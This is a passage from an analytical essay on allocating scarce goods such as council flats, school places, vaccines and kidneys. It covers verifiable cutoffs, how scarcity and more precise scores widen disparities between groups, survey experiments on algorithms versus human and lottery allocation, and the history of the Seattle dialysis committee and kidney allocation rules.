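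Cutoffs, the lowest scores that would have earned a place at each school, solve the verifiability problem. A pupil can check which schools would have admitted her with her score and whether she got the one she ranked highest among them. Similarly, if the council announces that nobody with fewer than 21 points got a flat, Evans can confirm that her 20 points were too few. She still has to trust the announcement, since the council could have invented the cutoff after housing a councillor's nephew who had 12 points. Hakimov, in the summary of a talk, describes this problem as a corrupt designer who switches the procedure or gives pupils false information. He and Raghavan show that cutoffs rule it out when the system also asks pupils for one school at a time, so that they can check the cutoffs against their own experience of the process. A laboratory experiment strongly supported both remedies.

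Reserved places make admissions harder to check. *Verifiable affirmative action in school admissions* (2025) considers schools that keep some seats for particular groups and open the rest to all. Whether pupils try for the open seats or the reserved ones first, they can verify essentially only one method of selection. A district that wants a more elaborate policy may have to accept that pupils can verify less of it.

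All of this work takes the recorded facts as given, so it cannot detect a deviation when an officer records them wrongly. Much real misconduct happens outside the formula. Grigoryan and Möller cite an inspector general's audit in Chicago in which nearly 6,900 of more than 18,200 elementary admissions failed. Some principals did not know the rules, some broke them to favour staff members' children or their own relatives, and some failures may have been paperwork errors.

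A deviation is defined as a conflict with an announced rule, so under opaque judgement, where no rule is announced, even all the applicants together could not prove one. Letting officials override a rule without recording it has nearly the same effect, because if Castillo complains that Evans got the garden flat, the council can reply that the officer made an exception. A published log of exceptions would let her check that claim, though she would still have to judge whether the reasons were good.

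### Ranking when there is little to share

Even a rule that officials follow perfectly can affect groups in ways nobody intended. Moon and Guha prove how the ranked and weighted versions of their model, described earlier, behave when groups are unevenly spread across the categories.

Suppose 1,000 people apply for flats, 200 from the north of a city and 800 from the south. The top category has 100 people, 80 of them from the north.

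| Rule | Flats | Northerners' chance | Southerners' chance | Gap in percentage points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict ranking of categories | 550 | 70% | 51.25% | 18.75 | 1.4 |
| Strict ranking of categories | 50 | 20% | 1.25% | 18.75 | 16 |
| Equal weight for each category | 50 | 11.7% | 3.3% | 8.3 | 3.5 |

When the supply falls from 550 flats to 50, the gap between the two groups' chances stays the same, but a northerner goes from being 1.4 times as likely as a southerner to get a flat to being 16 times as likely. An official who tracked only the gap would miss this change. Under strict ranking, a small change in supply can shift the ratio sharply when one group's chance is close to zero. Under weights, the ratio barely moves until there are enough flats for everyone in some category. However, the ratio under strict ranking stays at 16 in this example when there are fewer than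 100 flats, because everyone housed comes from the top category, and a group is shut out completely only if it has nobody in that category.

Moon and Guha's own example is milder. They took shelter figures from a large North American city and assumed that families had priority over single adults. With homes for 5% of the shelter population, 5.5% of refugees and 4.4% of other people would get one, so refugees would have a 26% better chance. Giving 70% of the homes to families and 30% to single adults would halve that advantage to 13%.

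With weights, half of the 50 flats in the invented city would go to people outside the top category, while 75 people inside it would get nothing. The ratios do not show this drawback. Moon and Guha take the categories as given and assume equal chances within each, so the model cannot show whether the northerners' advantage is unfair. If they are in the top category because they have no home, the rule is meant to give them that advantage. Moon and Guha also suggest that people in need experience scarcity as a ratio, while policymakers look at the gap. That is plausible, but the model contains no evidence on how anyone perceives their chances.

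### When a more precise score widens the gap

Moon, Tamura and Guha (2026), in *The Accuracy Trap*, replace the categories with a continuous score. Each person has a true level of risk, Z, which follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 in each of two groups. Group A's average is higher than group B's by an amount Δ. The agency cannot see Z, so it ranks people by a score:

Y = ρZ + √(1−ρ²)·ε

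Here ε is random noise, and ρ measures the score's precision, from 0 for pure noise to 1 for an exact reading of risk. The agency serves everyone who scores above a cutoff t. Let D be group A's chance of being served divided by group B's. For high cutoffs, D grows approximately in proportion to exp(tρΔ).

The two groups' average scores differ by ρΔ, and a bell curve thins out faster the further one goes into its tail. A fixed difference between the averages therefore matters more as the cutoff rises. Scarcity raises t and better prediction raises ρ, and because the formula multiplies them, each makes the other's effect larger. Moon and colleagues simulated two groups of 10,000 people with averages half a standard deviation apart. With those averages, the model gives these values of D:

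| Share of people served | Less precise score (ρ = 0.5) | Exact score (ρ = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| 5% | 1.7 | 2.9 |
| 1% | 2.0 | 3.9 |

The ratio grows exponentially with the cutoff, but the cutoff rises slowly as places become scarcer. With the exact score, cutting the supply of places from half the population to one person in a hundred raises the ratio from 1.5 to 3.9. That is a large increase, but well short of the "near-total exclusion" that Moon and colleagues warn of.

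They also tested the idea on two sets of real records. In one, they used a language model to read 37,201 case notes on 583 families at a Toronto child welfare agency, then scored each family by the share of notes showing no progress towards its goals. In the other, they built a model to predict deaths from breast cancer in American registry data. In both, the ratio between groups rose as places became scarcer, and it rose less when they added random noise to the scores. This is a weak test of the claim about precision, because adding noise to any score tends to hide differences between groups. It does not show that an agency widened a gap by replacing a poor prediction tool with a better one.

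More importantly, the formula is the same whatever Δ stands for, so it cannot settle whether a widening gap is an injustice. In the cancer data, the average predicted risk of dying within five years was 41.8% for Black patients and 32.5% for white patients. If places went to the 5% of patients at highest predicted risk, 8.8% of Black patients and 4.5% of white patients would get one. Many people would say that the score was working as intended, and that adding noise would help white patients only by passing over people in more danger. If Δ came from faulty records or a badly chosen outcome, however, a more precise score would reproduce the fault more faithfully. Moon and colleagues also assume that the score is equally precise for both groups, and they expect the disparity to be worse where records on group B are poorer.

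They also conclude that discretion protects group B in the model, because caseworkers rank people imprecisely and so give some of its members places that an exact ranking would have denied them. This treats a caseworker's judgement as random noise, unbiased between groups, although Moon and colleagues accept that racial bias in such decisions is well documented. Pokharel and colleagues instead assume that the caseworker sees exactly who would benefit. Neither model covers a caseworker who is sometimes perceptive and sometimes prejudiced.

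An agency that wants some randomness can add it openly. Moon and colleagues suggest sorting people into broad bands and drawing lots within each band. If the council treated everyone with 15 to 25 points as equal, Brandt, Evans and Dunne would have the same chance, and a one-point difference would no longer decide who got a home. But the council would lose whatever real information those points contained. Applicants would also need a way to check the draw. Sirguiado and Xie point out that people who cannot see the lottery numbers cannot tell whether officials used them. In Washington, D.C., in 2015, school officials let seven politically connected families bypass the lottery.

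## Survey experiments on who or what should decide

The models of what applicants could check do not show what they would accept. To find that out, researchers describe ways of sharing out a scarce good and ask members of the public which they prefer. The answers conflict. In one large American survey, most parents thought a predictive algorithm fairer than a rule, a lottery or a school counsellor, but participants in a later experiment reportedly ranked an algorithm near the bottom.

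### A person or a program

Many of these experiments offer only two options, a human decision-maker and a computer. In the first of three experiments published in 2022, about 120 people imagined applying for jobs at two companies, one where an experienced manager chose the staff and one where an AI program did. Participants rated the program as more impartial, but 77% wanted the manager, who they thought would give them a better chance. One participant complained that the program didn't take their charm into account.

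The second experiment asked 369 people to choose between an AI and a human decision-maker with known prejudices. When the prejudice worked in their favour, 63% chose the human, compared with 19% when it worked against them. Among those who knew about the prejudice but not its direction, 63% chose the AI. However, the researchers told everyone that the AI had no preferences about race, age or class, which no housing department can guarantee. The third experiment made the bias less explicit by asking people to imagine that others in their trade looked down on them. Most still preferred a human interviewer, but 41% wanted an AI, compared with 19% of people who imagined that others respected them.

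In Chugunova and Luhan's *Ruled by robots* (2024), pairs of players earned money in three online tasks, and then either a person or an algorithm redistributed it between them. According to Live Science's *Would you prefer AI to make major life decisions for you?*, 64% chose the algorithm. Yet players were more satisfied with the decisions that humans made, though they judged both kinds equally fair. Their ratings depended mainly on how much they received and on whether the split fitted some recognisable idea of fairness. They tolerated a split that differed from their own ideal if they could see a principle behind it, but reacted strongly against one that fitted no principle. A survey that asks people only which decider they want would miss these reactions.

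Information about performance can also change who or what people prefer to decide. Rolison, Gooding and colleagues (2024), in *Who should decide how limited healthcare resources are prioritized?*, asked 50 British residents to describe in their own words what makes someone good at ranking patients by urgency, then asked 800 people to rate staff and computer programs on those qualities. Participants credited staff with thought and feeling, and programs with freedom from bias and error. In three further experiments with 181 to 378 people each, participants preferred the program when it performed better, especially on bias and error. People were more resistant in earlier research that Rolison and colleagues cite, wanting a doctor to assess them even after learning that a program did as well or better, because they thought a program would overlook what was unusual about their case.

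### Parents and scarce tutors

Johnson and Zhang compared a predictive algorithm with four methods that schools already use, because public bodies rarely choose between an algorithm and one unconstrained human. In November 2021 they surveyed 5,606 Americans through NORC, a research organisation that recruits its panel by post, by telephone and in person, and they focused on the 4,378 who were parents. Each parent read that a school district, short of tutors after the pandemic, was considering replacing its current method with a model that predicted which pupils would have to repeat ninth grade. Johnson and Zhang randomly assigned each parent one of the four current methods to compare with the model. The figures are the percentages of parents who thought the model fairer.

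| Current method | All parents | College degree | High school or less | Liberal | Conservative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted lottery | 81 | 83 | 80 | 81 | 81 |
| Simple rule | 61 | 67 | 59 | 62 | 66 |
| Parents' requests | 56 | 70 | 40 | 62 | 32 |
| Counsellor's judgement | 54 | 64 | 48 | 58 | 52 |

The algorithm's lead over counsellors is small, and with about 1,100 parents making each comparison, sampling error is at least three percentage points either way. Parents' average certainty ratings were barely on the algorithm's side of the midpoint when it was compared with counsellors (3.12) and parents' requests (3.07). The average was 3.57 when it was compared with the lottery.

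The largest divides were over parents' requests. Conservatives objected to the model when it would replace parents, but they did not oppose algorithms in general, since they preferred the model to the rule slightly more often than liberals did. Johnson and Zhang had expected race to shape people's answers but found few consistent patterns, and changing the racial make-up of the imaginary district made no difference.

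Johnson and Zhang classified 422 of the parents' explanations for their choices by hand and used a language model for the other 3,890. Nearly everyone who mentioned targeting wanted tutors to go to the pupils who needed them most, which explains why the lottery did so badly even with weights. Parents disagreed about who could recognise need. Some feared that a counsellor's feelings about a child would get in the way. Others thought only a person could know what was happening in a child's home, and one wrote, "The predictive model doesn't SEE what's going on." This split fits Kiviat's distinction between cases and stories well, as supporters of the model trusted the case while its opponents wanted someone to hear the story.

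Johnson and Zhang then told the parents that, a year after adopting the model, the district had found that it never recommended a tutor for children who moved between schools, many of whom came from poorer families. The model had no old test scores for these children, so it wrongly rated them as low need. Before hearing this, 63% of parents had called the model fairer than the alternative. Afterwards, 43% said the district should use it. Among parents who had first favoured the model, about 44% of those with a high-school education or less now opposed it, compared with 34% of graduates.

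Support would probably fall less in a real scandal than it did in this experiment. Parents read about the model's bias but nothing about bias among counsellors, they answered immediately afterwards, and the question had changed. Even so, four in ten would have kept a model that never gave these children a tutor. The parents who still supported it were disproportionately those whose own children were least likely to be harmed by the fault, so their support is poor evidence that the model was worth keeping.

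### An algorithm near the bottom

*Resource Allocation by Algorithms: People Prefer Almost Any Alternative* (2026), in *AI and Society*, reportedly found almost the opposite. More than 1,400 people considered five different goods, and the algorithm came out near the bottom.

Differences in the alternatives offered could explain part of the conflict between the findings. Johnson and Zhang's algorithm was the same in all four comparisons, yet its support ranged from 54% to 81%. A small change in how they described counsellors or parents' requests could have put either one ahead of the algorithm, though the lottery would have needed a much larger change. The question format matters too, because a two-way choice doesn't record how strongly a parent prefers the model. A method can therefore win every pairing and still get a lukewarm average when people rate each option separately.

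How the algorithm is described probably matters at least as much. In surveys reported in *Do People Like Algorithms?*, a brief account of the data behind an algorithm changed many people's choice between it and a human, but at least a third of the people in the tested groups made the same choice whatever they read. Bambauer and Risch (2022), in *Worse Than Human?*, likewise found that consumers' choices between a human and an algorithm shifted with the information they were given about costs and benefits. The parents in Johnson and Zhang's study knew which two factors the model considered, what it predicted and that the district wanted to find children who needed help.

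People who hear only that "an algorithm" will decide have to guess its purpose, and they may guess a bad one. Dietvorst and Bartels (2022), in *Consumers Object to Algorithms Making Morally Relevant Tradeoffs*, found that consumers expect algorithms, more than humans, to maximise some measured outcome, and object to this when the trade-off is moral. Someone told only that an algorithm would let the council's two flats might imagine it choosing the households that would save the council the most money, and leaving Dunne at the top of the stairs because moving her would save too little. A council that used the same software to rank people by need could meet less resistance.

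Johnson and Zhang's results count against a simple version of another possible explanation, that people dislike methods they cannot understand. Participants preferred a predictive model to a rule with an income cut-off and to a lottery, though the rule is easier to understand than the model and the lottery is easier still. Several parents preferred the model because it used more information than a test score and a family's income. People may still need to feel that they roughly understand a method before they will consider it, and the parents had read enough about the model to feel that. To separate the two ideas, an experiment would have to keep the algorithm the same and change only how well people understood it.

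The good at stake may matter as well. A child who doesn't get a tutor still has a teacher, whereas a patient who doesn't get an organ may die. In a framing experiment that Spiwoks helped to design, people avoided algorithms more often when a mistake would have more serious consequences. That fits a study in which people disliked algorithms for goods more important than tutoring. But *Should AI allocate livers for transplant?* reports that its participants appeared to support using AI for one of the most serious allocation decisions. People can approve of AI in liver allocation and still prefer another method, so the two findings do not directly contradict each other. Still, they make it unlikely that seriousness alone produced the clash.

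How much people want a good also varies more for some goods than for others. According to the American Marketing Association's *How to Distribute Scarce Goods and Services* (2021), people find queues and markets less appropriate when everyone wants a thing about equally, because waiting or paying is then a poor sign of who wants it most. People might therefore find a queue more appropriate for flats in different neighbourhoods than for kidneys. An algorithm could rank differently for two goods simply because people's views of queues and markets differ between them.

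Differences between the samples are a weaker explanation. Johnson and Zhang found similar results in their general-population sample, although people without children thought less of parents' requests. Education and politics affect the answers, but the usual bias of online volunteers would not obviously produce hostility to algorithms, because such samples tend to include too few conservatives, the group most likely to prefer parents' requests to the model. The survey's date could matter more. Parents answered a year before the release of ChatGPT, when fewer of them had dealt with an AI system directly. Repeating the survey would show whether their opinions have changed.

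The best-supported explanations are therefore the alternatives the program was compared with and the way it was described, because preferences changed when experiments varied them. Neither study shows how people would receive a particular public body's system. Most of the programs in these experiments score people from fixed records. The AI interviewer in the 2022 experiment is closer to an AI agent, because it asked candidates questions and judged their replies, and most people in both groups turned it down.

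### Lotteries against expert committees

The dislike of lotteries is much more consistent than the attitude to algorithms. Thomas, Roope and colleagues (2025), in *Lottery or Triage?*, surveyed 15,380 people in 14 countries between November 2020 and May 2021, when Covid vaccines were scarce. Respondents read about a hypothetical clinic with 500 doses for 1,000 nurses. Half read that the clinic would draw names from a large container, and the other half that an independent committee of doctors would study the nurses' medical histories and choose the 500 who would benefit most. Respondents then rated, from 0 to 100, how far they agreed that the method was appropriate.

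| Country | Lottery | Expert committee |
|---|---|---|
| Chile | 21 | 51 |
| France | 22 | 54 |
| Spain | 29 | 61 |
| United Kingdom | 34 | 66 |
| United States | 50 | 64 |
| China | 61 | 69 |
| India | 62 | 70 |
| All 14 countries | 37 | 61 |

The committee scored higher than the lottery in every country, though in India the difference could be due to chance. In most countries, the most common score for the lottery was at or near zero. Support for the committee varied much less between countries. People on the political right gave the lottery a higher average score (50) than people on the left (28). Thomas and colleagues also say in their abstract that higher incomes are associated with more support for lotteries, but they report a lower average for richer respondents (36) than for poorer ones (43).

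The wording favoured the committee. Its doctors had no connection with the clinic, did not know the nurses and had a stated aim, so respondents had little reason to suspect favouritism. Thomas and colleagues accept that the text may also have implied that doctors could tell exactly who would benefit most. Among 1,000 working-age nurses, many differences in benefit would have been small or unknowable. Most respondents came from volunteer survey panels, which makes the national averages less reliable, but the comparison between the two versions is still reliable because respondents were assigned to them at random.

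Ethicists usually recommend lotteries for choosing between people with equal claims, but the public is reluctant to use them even then. Thomas and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which Dutch students had one hospital bed for two patients, each of whom would die without it. Most students said the two were equally deserving, but only 17% chose to toss a coin. The rest picked one of the patients. In laboratory experiments on who should get a large reward, people preferred criteria to a lottery, even when the lottery gave them the same odds. They accepted the lottery more readily if they could first make a choice that had no effect on the result.

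In *Fair allocation of resources in the moral dilemma of triage*, respondents rated principles for allocating ventilators. Giving priority to the patients most likely to survive had the highest average rating, 5.0, followed by priority for the youngest (4.4) and the sickest (4.2). First come, first served averaged 3.3 and random selection 2.4. Respondents approved of several principles that would often lead to different choices of patient, so a hospital that published one could expect objections from supporters of the others.

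Evidence on weighted lotteries is more mixed. Yang, Melkonyan and Safra (2025), in *Fairness preferences over allocation of scarce medical resources*, followed 301 people for three years and asked about two patients of different ages. Only 17% favoured equal chances, while 63% favoured the younger patient and 20% the older. Yang and colleagues read this as strong support for lotteries weighted by the strength of each patient's claim. However, the percentages don't measure whether people would choose a draw over a doctor's decision. When Johnson and Zhang offered parents a choice between a weighted lottery and a model, four in five rejected the lottery.

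### The missing comparison

None of this directly tests a published rule against opaque judgement. Johnson and Zhang told parents what the counsellors would consider, and Thomas and colleagues told respondents what the doctors were trying to achieve. Both experiments therefore asked people about judgement with a disclosed purpose, and they liked it fairly well.

Johnson and Zhang also never asked parents to choose between the rule and the counsellor. But the model beat the rule by a wider margin than it beat the counsellor, which suggests parents liked the counsellor slightly more than the rule, although the average marks for certainty hardly differ. The rule was crude, and a more detailed points table might have done better. Still, the result doesn't support the idea that people prefer any published rule to any human judgement.

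Research by Bruine de Bruin and colleagues, summarised by Thomas and colleagues, comes closest to testing disclosure. People who had missed out on a vaccine at first and later became eligible were 22% more likely to refuse it if a lottery had passed them over than if the method was unspecified. Refusal was higher still when the method had given priority to groups such as high-risk people in shared housing. These results appear to support the prediction that publishing a rule lowers acceptance by showing people why they lost, but they have another possible explanation. People who learn that high-risk people came first may reasonably conclude that they are in less danger and can do without the vaccine, whereas a kidney patient could not draw that conclusion from being low on a list.

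People may also approve of an allocation method because they approve of who benefits. Lünich and Kieslich (2022), in *Exploring the roles of trust and social group preference*, asked about vaccinating particular social groups, including prisoners. Whether people saw the allocation as legitimate depended partly on whether they wanted that group to have the vaccine, and this was equally true whether a human or an algorithm decided. A respondent who approves of doctors choosing the nurses who benefit most may therefore be endorsing that outcome and have no opinion about committees.

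A vignette cannot show how people react when a public body refuses them a real kidney or flat. Respondents lose nothing by calling a method fair, and most have never been on a waiting list. They usually judge the method before anyone has won or lost. Evans would judge it after losing by one point and going back to her friend's sofa, and she might then look for mistakes, compare herself with Brandt, appeal or stop applying. The 2022 experiments suggest that expected advantage strongly affects which decider people want, and the players in *Ruled by robots* judged decisions largely by what they had received. Both findings are reasons to expect people who lose something important to be less accepting than the surveys imply, but how much less depends on the good, the institution and what they learn about the decision.

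## Experiments on reasons, disclosure and human involvement

Asking people to choose between methods does not show which features of a method they respond to. Other experimenters have therefore kept most of a decision the same and varied features such as whether applicants get a reason or can appeal. Several of these features raise acceptance, including some that give people very little information or protection.

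### Criteria, reasons and empty phrases

Henning and Langenbach (2024), in *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, came close to testing what happens when an authority discloses its criteria. They showed 4,250 people in Germany decisions about a daycare place, a refugee's request to move to another reception centre, and admission to a master's degree. In the daycare case, the authority told a mother in writing that it could not offer her child a place. Some participants saw only the decision, while others also saw one of four kinds of reason. About half saw an official's signature, and the rest saw a notice that the decision was fully automated. Participants rated the fairness of the outcome and of the applicant's treatment on seven-point scales. The table shows how much each kind of reason raised the average rating across the three cases, compared with no reason.

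| Reason given | Ms L's case | Official decides | Computer decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty phrase | The authority followed the applicable regulations | +0.39 | +0.30 |
| General criteria | Places depend on capacity at the chosen centres, with the aim of care near home from the date requested | +0.34 | +0.48 |
| Criteria plus the cause | The centres she chose are full | +0.82 | +1.22 |
| Criteria plus what would have changed the result | She could have had an offer if she had considered centres further away | +0.74 | +1.10 |

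When an official decided, stating the criteria led to no higher ratings than claiming to have followed the regulations, though it led to slightly higher ratings when a computer decided. Reasons about the particular case had a much larger effect, especially for automated decisions. Without a reason, people rated an automated decision 0.58 points lower than an official's, but explaining the cause cut this gap to about 0.2. People rated an automated decision with that explanation about 0.6 points higher than an official's decision with no reason.

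However, the criteria in the daycare letter were vague and did not set an order of priority among children, so the experiment did not test a priority rule like the council's points table. The pattern also varied between cases. When an official decided on the master's application, the empty phrase did better than the general criteria and about as well as a reason specific to the applicant.

*Explaining Why the Computer Says No* (Grimmelikhuijsen, 2023) compared how making an algorithm accessible and explaining its decision affect trust. It used two cases: a refused visa, where officials have little discretion, and a suspicion of welfare fraud, where they have more. Explanations had the stronger effect, but the effects were not consistent across the two cases. *A Replication of "Explaining Why the Computer Says No"* (Fang, Zhou and Chen, 2025) repeated the experiment in China. Explanations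 again increased trust, but so did access to the algorithm, and both had more effect where officials had more discretion. Explanations therefore seem to increase trust fairly reliably, while the benefit of making the algorithm accessible may depend on the country.

Research on political decisions supports the same conclusion. In vignette experiments about decisions in schools, de Fine Licht, Naurin and colleagues (2011) found that people were more willing to accept the process if decision-makers carefully explained their reasoning afterwards, even when they had decided behind closed doors. Making the whole process public increased acceptance further only if the discussion came close to an ideal of respectful, rational argument. These findings lend some support to Daniels and Sabin's publicity condition, which does not require officials to deliberate in public.

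*Transparency actually*, by de Fine Licht, reports a less encouraging result from an experiment with 1,099 people. Those who believed a decision process was transparent thought it fairer and were more willing to accept the decision. But their belief came largely from cues, such as an outside source's statement about the process, rather than from how transparent it really was. Actual transparency had no direct effect on acceptance. A newspaper article praising a council's openness might therefore do more to increase acceptance of its decisions than publishing its points table.

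Openness may also help less when decisions trade off people's lives or well-being, as De Fine Licht (2014) argues in *Policy Area as a Potential Moderator of Transparency Effects*. Calabresi and Bobbitt's account of tragic choices would predict this. Results about daycare places may therefore not apply well to kidney allocation.

### A chance to be heard

Aljuneidi, Heuten and colleagues (2023), in *Did That AI Just Charge Me a Fine?*, studied how people responded to a self-service kiosk that decided whether to impose or waive a fine. The kiosk appeared to work by itself, but a hidden person controlled it (a "Wizard of Oz" set-up). Participants did not generally object to a machine having this discretion. They thought better of the decision when they had taken part in it through a dialogue, and their views also depended on the justification they got and on whether they stood to gain.

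Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia found in *Having Your Day in Robot Court* that people also tend to see proceedings before an AI judge as less fair than those before a human judge. Their experiments suggest that better procedures can narrow this gap. Henning and Langenbach cite the experiments as evidence that a right to a hearing makes automated decisions seem fairer.

Talking to a system does not always help, though. In *From Explaining to Engaging*, Aljuneidi, Heuten and colleagues (2025) gave 562 people an online scenario in which an AI made a child welfare decision. Some got a fixed explanation, some could reorder the factors behind the decision, and some could ask questions about it. How interactive the explanation was had no significant effect on how fair people thought the decision was or on their willingness to adopt the system. The explanation's content and people's existing views of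 AI had more influence.

The two results may differ because people want to influence a decision and gain little from discussing it afterwards. But *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2026) cites a 1990 experiment in which having a say made people see a decision as fairer even when it was too late to change anything. The setting may also matter, because answering questions at a kiosk about one's own fine is more like a hearing than clicking through an explanation of a decision about an imaginary child.

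### Appeals and human review

In December 2019, Horvath, James and colleagues asked 2,143 people in the UK to choose between pairs of systems for processing visas or parking permits (*Citizens' acceptance of artificial intelligence in public services*, 2023). This was a conjoint experiment, which varies several features at random to estimate how much each affects people's choices. All the systems used AI, and the human share of the decision ranged from none to 75%. People preferred systems that allowed appeals and disclosed how the algorithm worked. The human share influenced their choices less than cost or accuracy did.

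For visas, and for parking permits that depended on where people lived, participants preferred the largest human share. For parking permits that depended on need and caring responsibilities, where officials had a lot of discretion, they preferred a human share of only 25%. Participants may have feared favouritism, but Horvath and colleagues changed both the grounds for a permit and the amount of discretion, so it is unclear which change made people want less human involvement.

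Wang and colleagues ran a newer conjoint experiment with 1,919 American job seekers, who each made eight choices between hiring systems. This table shows how much each feature raised the chance that participants chose a system.

| Feature | Increase in percentage points |
|---|---|
| AI makes suggestions and a human decides, instead of AI deciding alone | 28.7 |
| AI screens applicants first and a human decides, instead of AI deciding alone | 25.7 |
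| Wrongful rejections fall from 30% to 10% of qualified applicants | 28.5 |
| A human reviews a rejection on appeal | 15.6 |
| Applicants can ask for a human evaluation from the start | 12.9 |
| Applicants get a meaningful explanation | 12.8 |
| An independent body audits the system for bias | 6.8 |

Wang and colleagues tested whether people value these procedures only because they correct mistakes. If so, an appeal should be worth more when the system wrongly rejects 30% of qualified applicants rather than 10%. Yet its value hardly changed, and the data were precise enough to rule out a change of more than about three percentage points. If anything, participants valued human involvement slightly less at the highest error rate. They also preferred AI suggestions to AI screening by the same small margin at every error rate, although under screening no human sees the applicants the AI rejects.

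These results fit the idea that people value an appeal partly as a sign of respect, but there are other explanations. Participants knew only that an appeal was available, so they may have doubted it would work in a system that made many mistakes, or taken it as a sign that the employer was careful. People comparing two lists of six features may also just count the attractive ones, which would keep the value of each feature steady. Unlike Evans, who has only one council to ask, a rejected job seeker can apply elsewhere.

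The human's role in a decision may matter more than whether a human is involved at all. Yurrita Semperena, Draws and colleagues (2023) found in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making* that, in a loan scenario, explanations and the ability to contest a decision made it seem fairer, but they found no such effect for a human who stepped in when the AI was unsure. In *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, however, Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025) asked 223 people about a city looking for illegal holiday lets, and participants thought a human working with an AI was more able and better-intentioned than an AI alone. Whether the AI used fixed rules or probabilities made no clear difference, which suggests that the distinction between a points score and a predictive score may matter less to the public than to specialists.

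*Balancing Automation and Discretion* (Aljuneidi, Heuten and colleagues, 2026) used the kiosk again with 43 participants, who each renewed an ID card and applied for social housing. The AI decided alone for some participants, decided under human supervision for others, and advised a human decision-maker for the rest. Neither the stakes nor the human's role significantly affected participants' ratings. In interviews, however, participants said they valued human involvement and wanted it to be more than symbolic. They also wanted a dialogue before the decision, to explain their circumstances, and another afterwards, to help them appeal.

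Aljuneidi and colleagues take the contrast as a sign that standard measures are limited, but the small sample is at least as good an explanation. With about 14 people per arrangement, the experiment could reliably detect only very large differences, of around one standard deviation or more. Its failure to find an effect is therefore weak evidence that people don't care who decides. The interviews show what participants wanted when asked, but not whether a human role would have changed their acceptance of a refusal.

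### People who lose

Few of these participants had lost anything themselves, as in the surveys comparing methods, but there are hints that losing changes people's judgement. Parents, who could more easily imagine being in Ms L's position, rated her refusal less fair than people without children did.

In *AI and Collective Decisions*, Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) asked 181 people to vote on three proposals, such as a $30 minimum wage, and then told all of them that they had lost every vote. Before voting, about half had been interviewed aloud by an AI for 45 minutes about their lives and opinions. About half of those interviewed, and about half of the rest, also explored a display that arranged interviewees by how likely they were to support the proposal, and could listen to recordings of interviewees' experiences.

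The display raised trust in the decision by 0.71 standard deviations and understanding of it by 0.77. Its effect on willingness to abide by the decision was smaller, at 0.34, and less certain. The display seems to have made losing more acceptable, but it did not measurably change people's support for the policies themselves.

The interview increased how heard people felt by 0.51 standard deviations but did not significantly raise their trust. Among people who had been interviewed, the display raised trust by only about 0.18 standard deviations. Fulay and colleagues suggest that these people felt more invested in the process and so reacted worse to losing. If that is right, a long visit from a housing officer could make a later refusal harder for Evans to accept.

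The experiment had no winners for comparison, so it cannot show whether the display helps losers in particular. Wang and colleagues cite a 1996 review which concluded that fair procedure matters most to people with unfavourable outcomes. If so, a survey that mixed winners with losers would underestimate how much reasons and appeals matter to the losers. But losing a simulated vote has very little effect on a person's life, and none of these experiments compared people who had received a scarce public good with people who had been denied one.

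### When an explanation persuades without justifying

Fulay and colleagues decided the results in advance and chose which interviewees each participant saw to match those results. Supporters of a higher minimum wage saw a crowd that leaned against it, and opponents saw a crowd that leaned in favor. This was a sensible way to ensure that every participant lost, but it means that the display raised trust in a result without providing any evidence for it. Some participants rightly suspected that the vote percentages were not real. Hearing their own recordings reassured them, correctly, that the people in the display were real.

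Something similar can happen with an honest letter. Readers can judge whether a reason is relevant and specific, but they cannot see everything that determines whether the decision was well founded, such as the other applicants' files. Ms L learns that the daycare centres are full, but not who got the places or why those children came first. The explanation would be just as true if the authority had given the places to officials' friends.

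Suppose the council has one flat left for Brandt or Evans. It can turn Evans down and tell her that the flat went to someone who sleeps in a night shelter and has waited longer, or turn Brandt down and tell him that it went to someone in danger from a violent partner. Both reasons are accurate and relevant, and either household might accept the one it got. But an official or an AI agent could toss a coin and then write whichever letter fitted the result, so the quality of the letter is no evidence of how the council decided.

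People have better grounds for accepting a decision if somebody can check the reason given for it. If the council tells Evans that two more points would have put her ahead of Brandt, an auditor can recount the points. A claim to have followed the regulations gives the auditor much less to check, but in Henning and Langenbach's experiment it improved an official's perceived fairness as much as stating the criteria did.

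Human review can have the same drawback. Reviewers may defer to the recommendation they are supposed to check, or make it worse when they step in. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment by Sele and Chugunova (2024) in which adding a human made people more willing to use an automated system but made its decisions less accurate.

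## Organ allocation by published ranking

Little was at stake in those experiments, but organ allocation has six decades of records about patients whose lives depended on the result. The records cover allocation by opaque judgement, allocation by published ranking, and what happened when people found out that officials were not following the ranking.

### The Seattle committee

Long-term dialysis became possible in 1960, when the Seattle doctor Belding Scribner devised a tube that could stay in a patient's arm between sessions. The kidney centre that opened in Seattle in 1962 had room for only a few of the people who needed dialysis. Doctors ruled out those they considered medically unsuitable, and a committee of seven anonymous members, known as the "God committee", chose among the rest. The members included a minister, a banker, a housewife and a labour leader. Nobody had given them criteria,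 so they made up their own.

The public learned about those criteria in November 1962, when Life magazine published *They Decide Who Lives, Who Dies* by the journalist Shana Alexander. Committee members considered income, education, churchgoing and dependants. One suggested also considering a surviving parent's chances of remarrying, reasoning that a widow with three children would find a husband more easily than a widow with six. In 1968 the psychiatrist David Sanders and the lawyer Jesse Dukeminier accused the committee of judging patients by its own middle-class values, which they argued would count against a nonconformist like Henry David Thoreau.

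These critics objected to any judgment of social worth, so publishing the criteria would not have satisfied them. But because the criteria were secret, nobody could object to them sooner. Congress largely ended the dialysis shortage in 1972 by having Medicare, the federal health insurance programme, pay for nearly everyone with kidney failure, but more funding cannot end the shortage of donated kidneys in the same way.

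### Rewriting the kidney rule in public

By the early 2000s the United States ranked kidney patients mainly by how long they had been on the waiting list. David Robinson's *Voices in the Code* (2022) describes the decade of committee work, public meetings and written comments that replaced this rule. An early proposal presented at a public meeting in 2007 would have ranked patients largely by how many extra years of life a transplant would give them. Simulations predicted a large gain in total years lived, but the proposal would have shifted many kidneys from older patients to younger ones, and older patients and their doctors objected. A later version matched most kidneys to patients of roughly the donor's age. Federal civil rights officials warned that this might be unlawful age discrimination.

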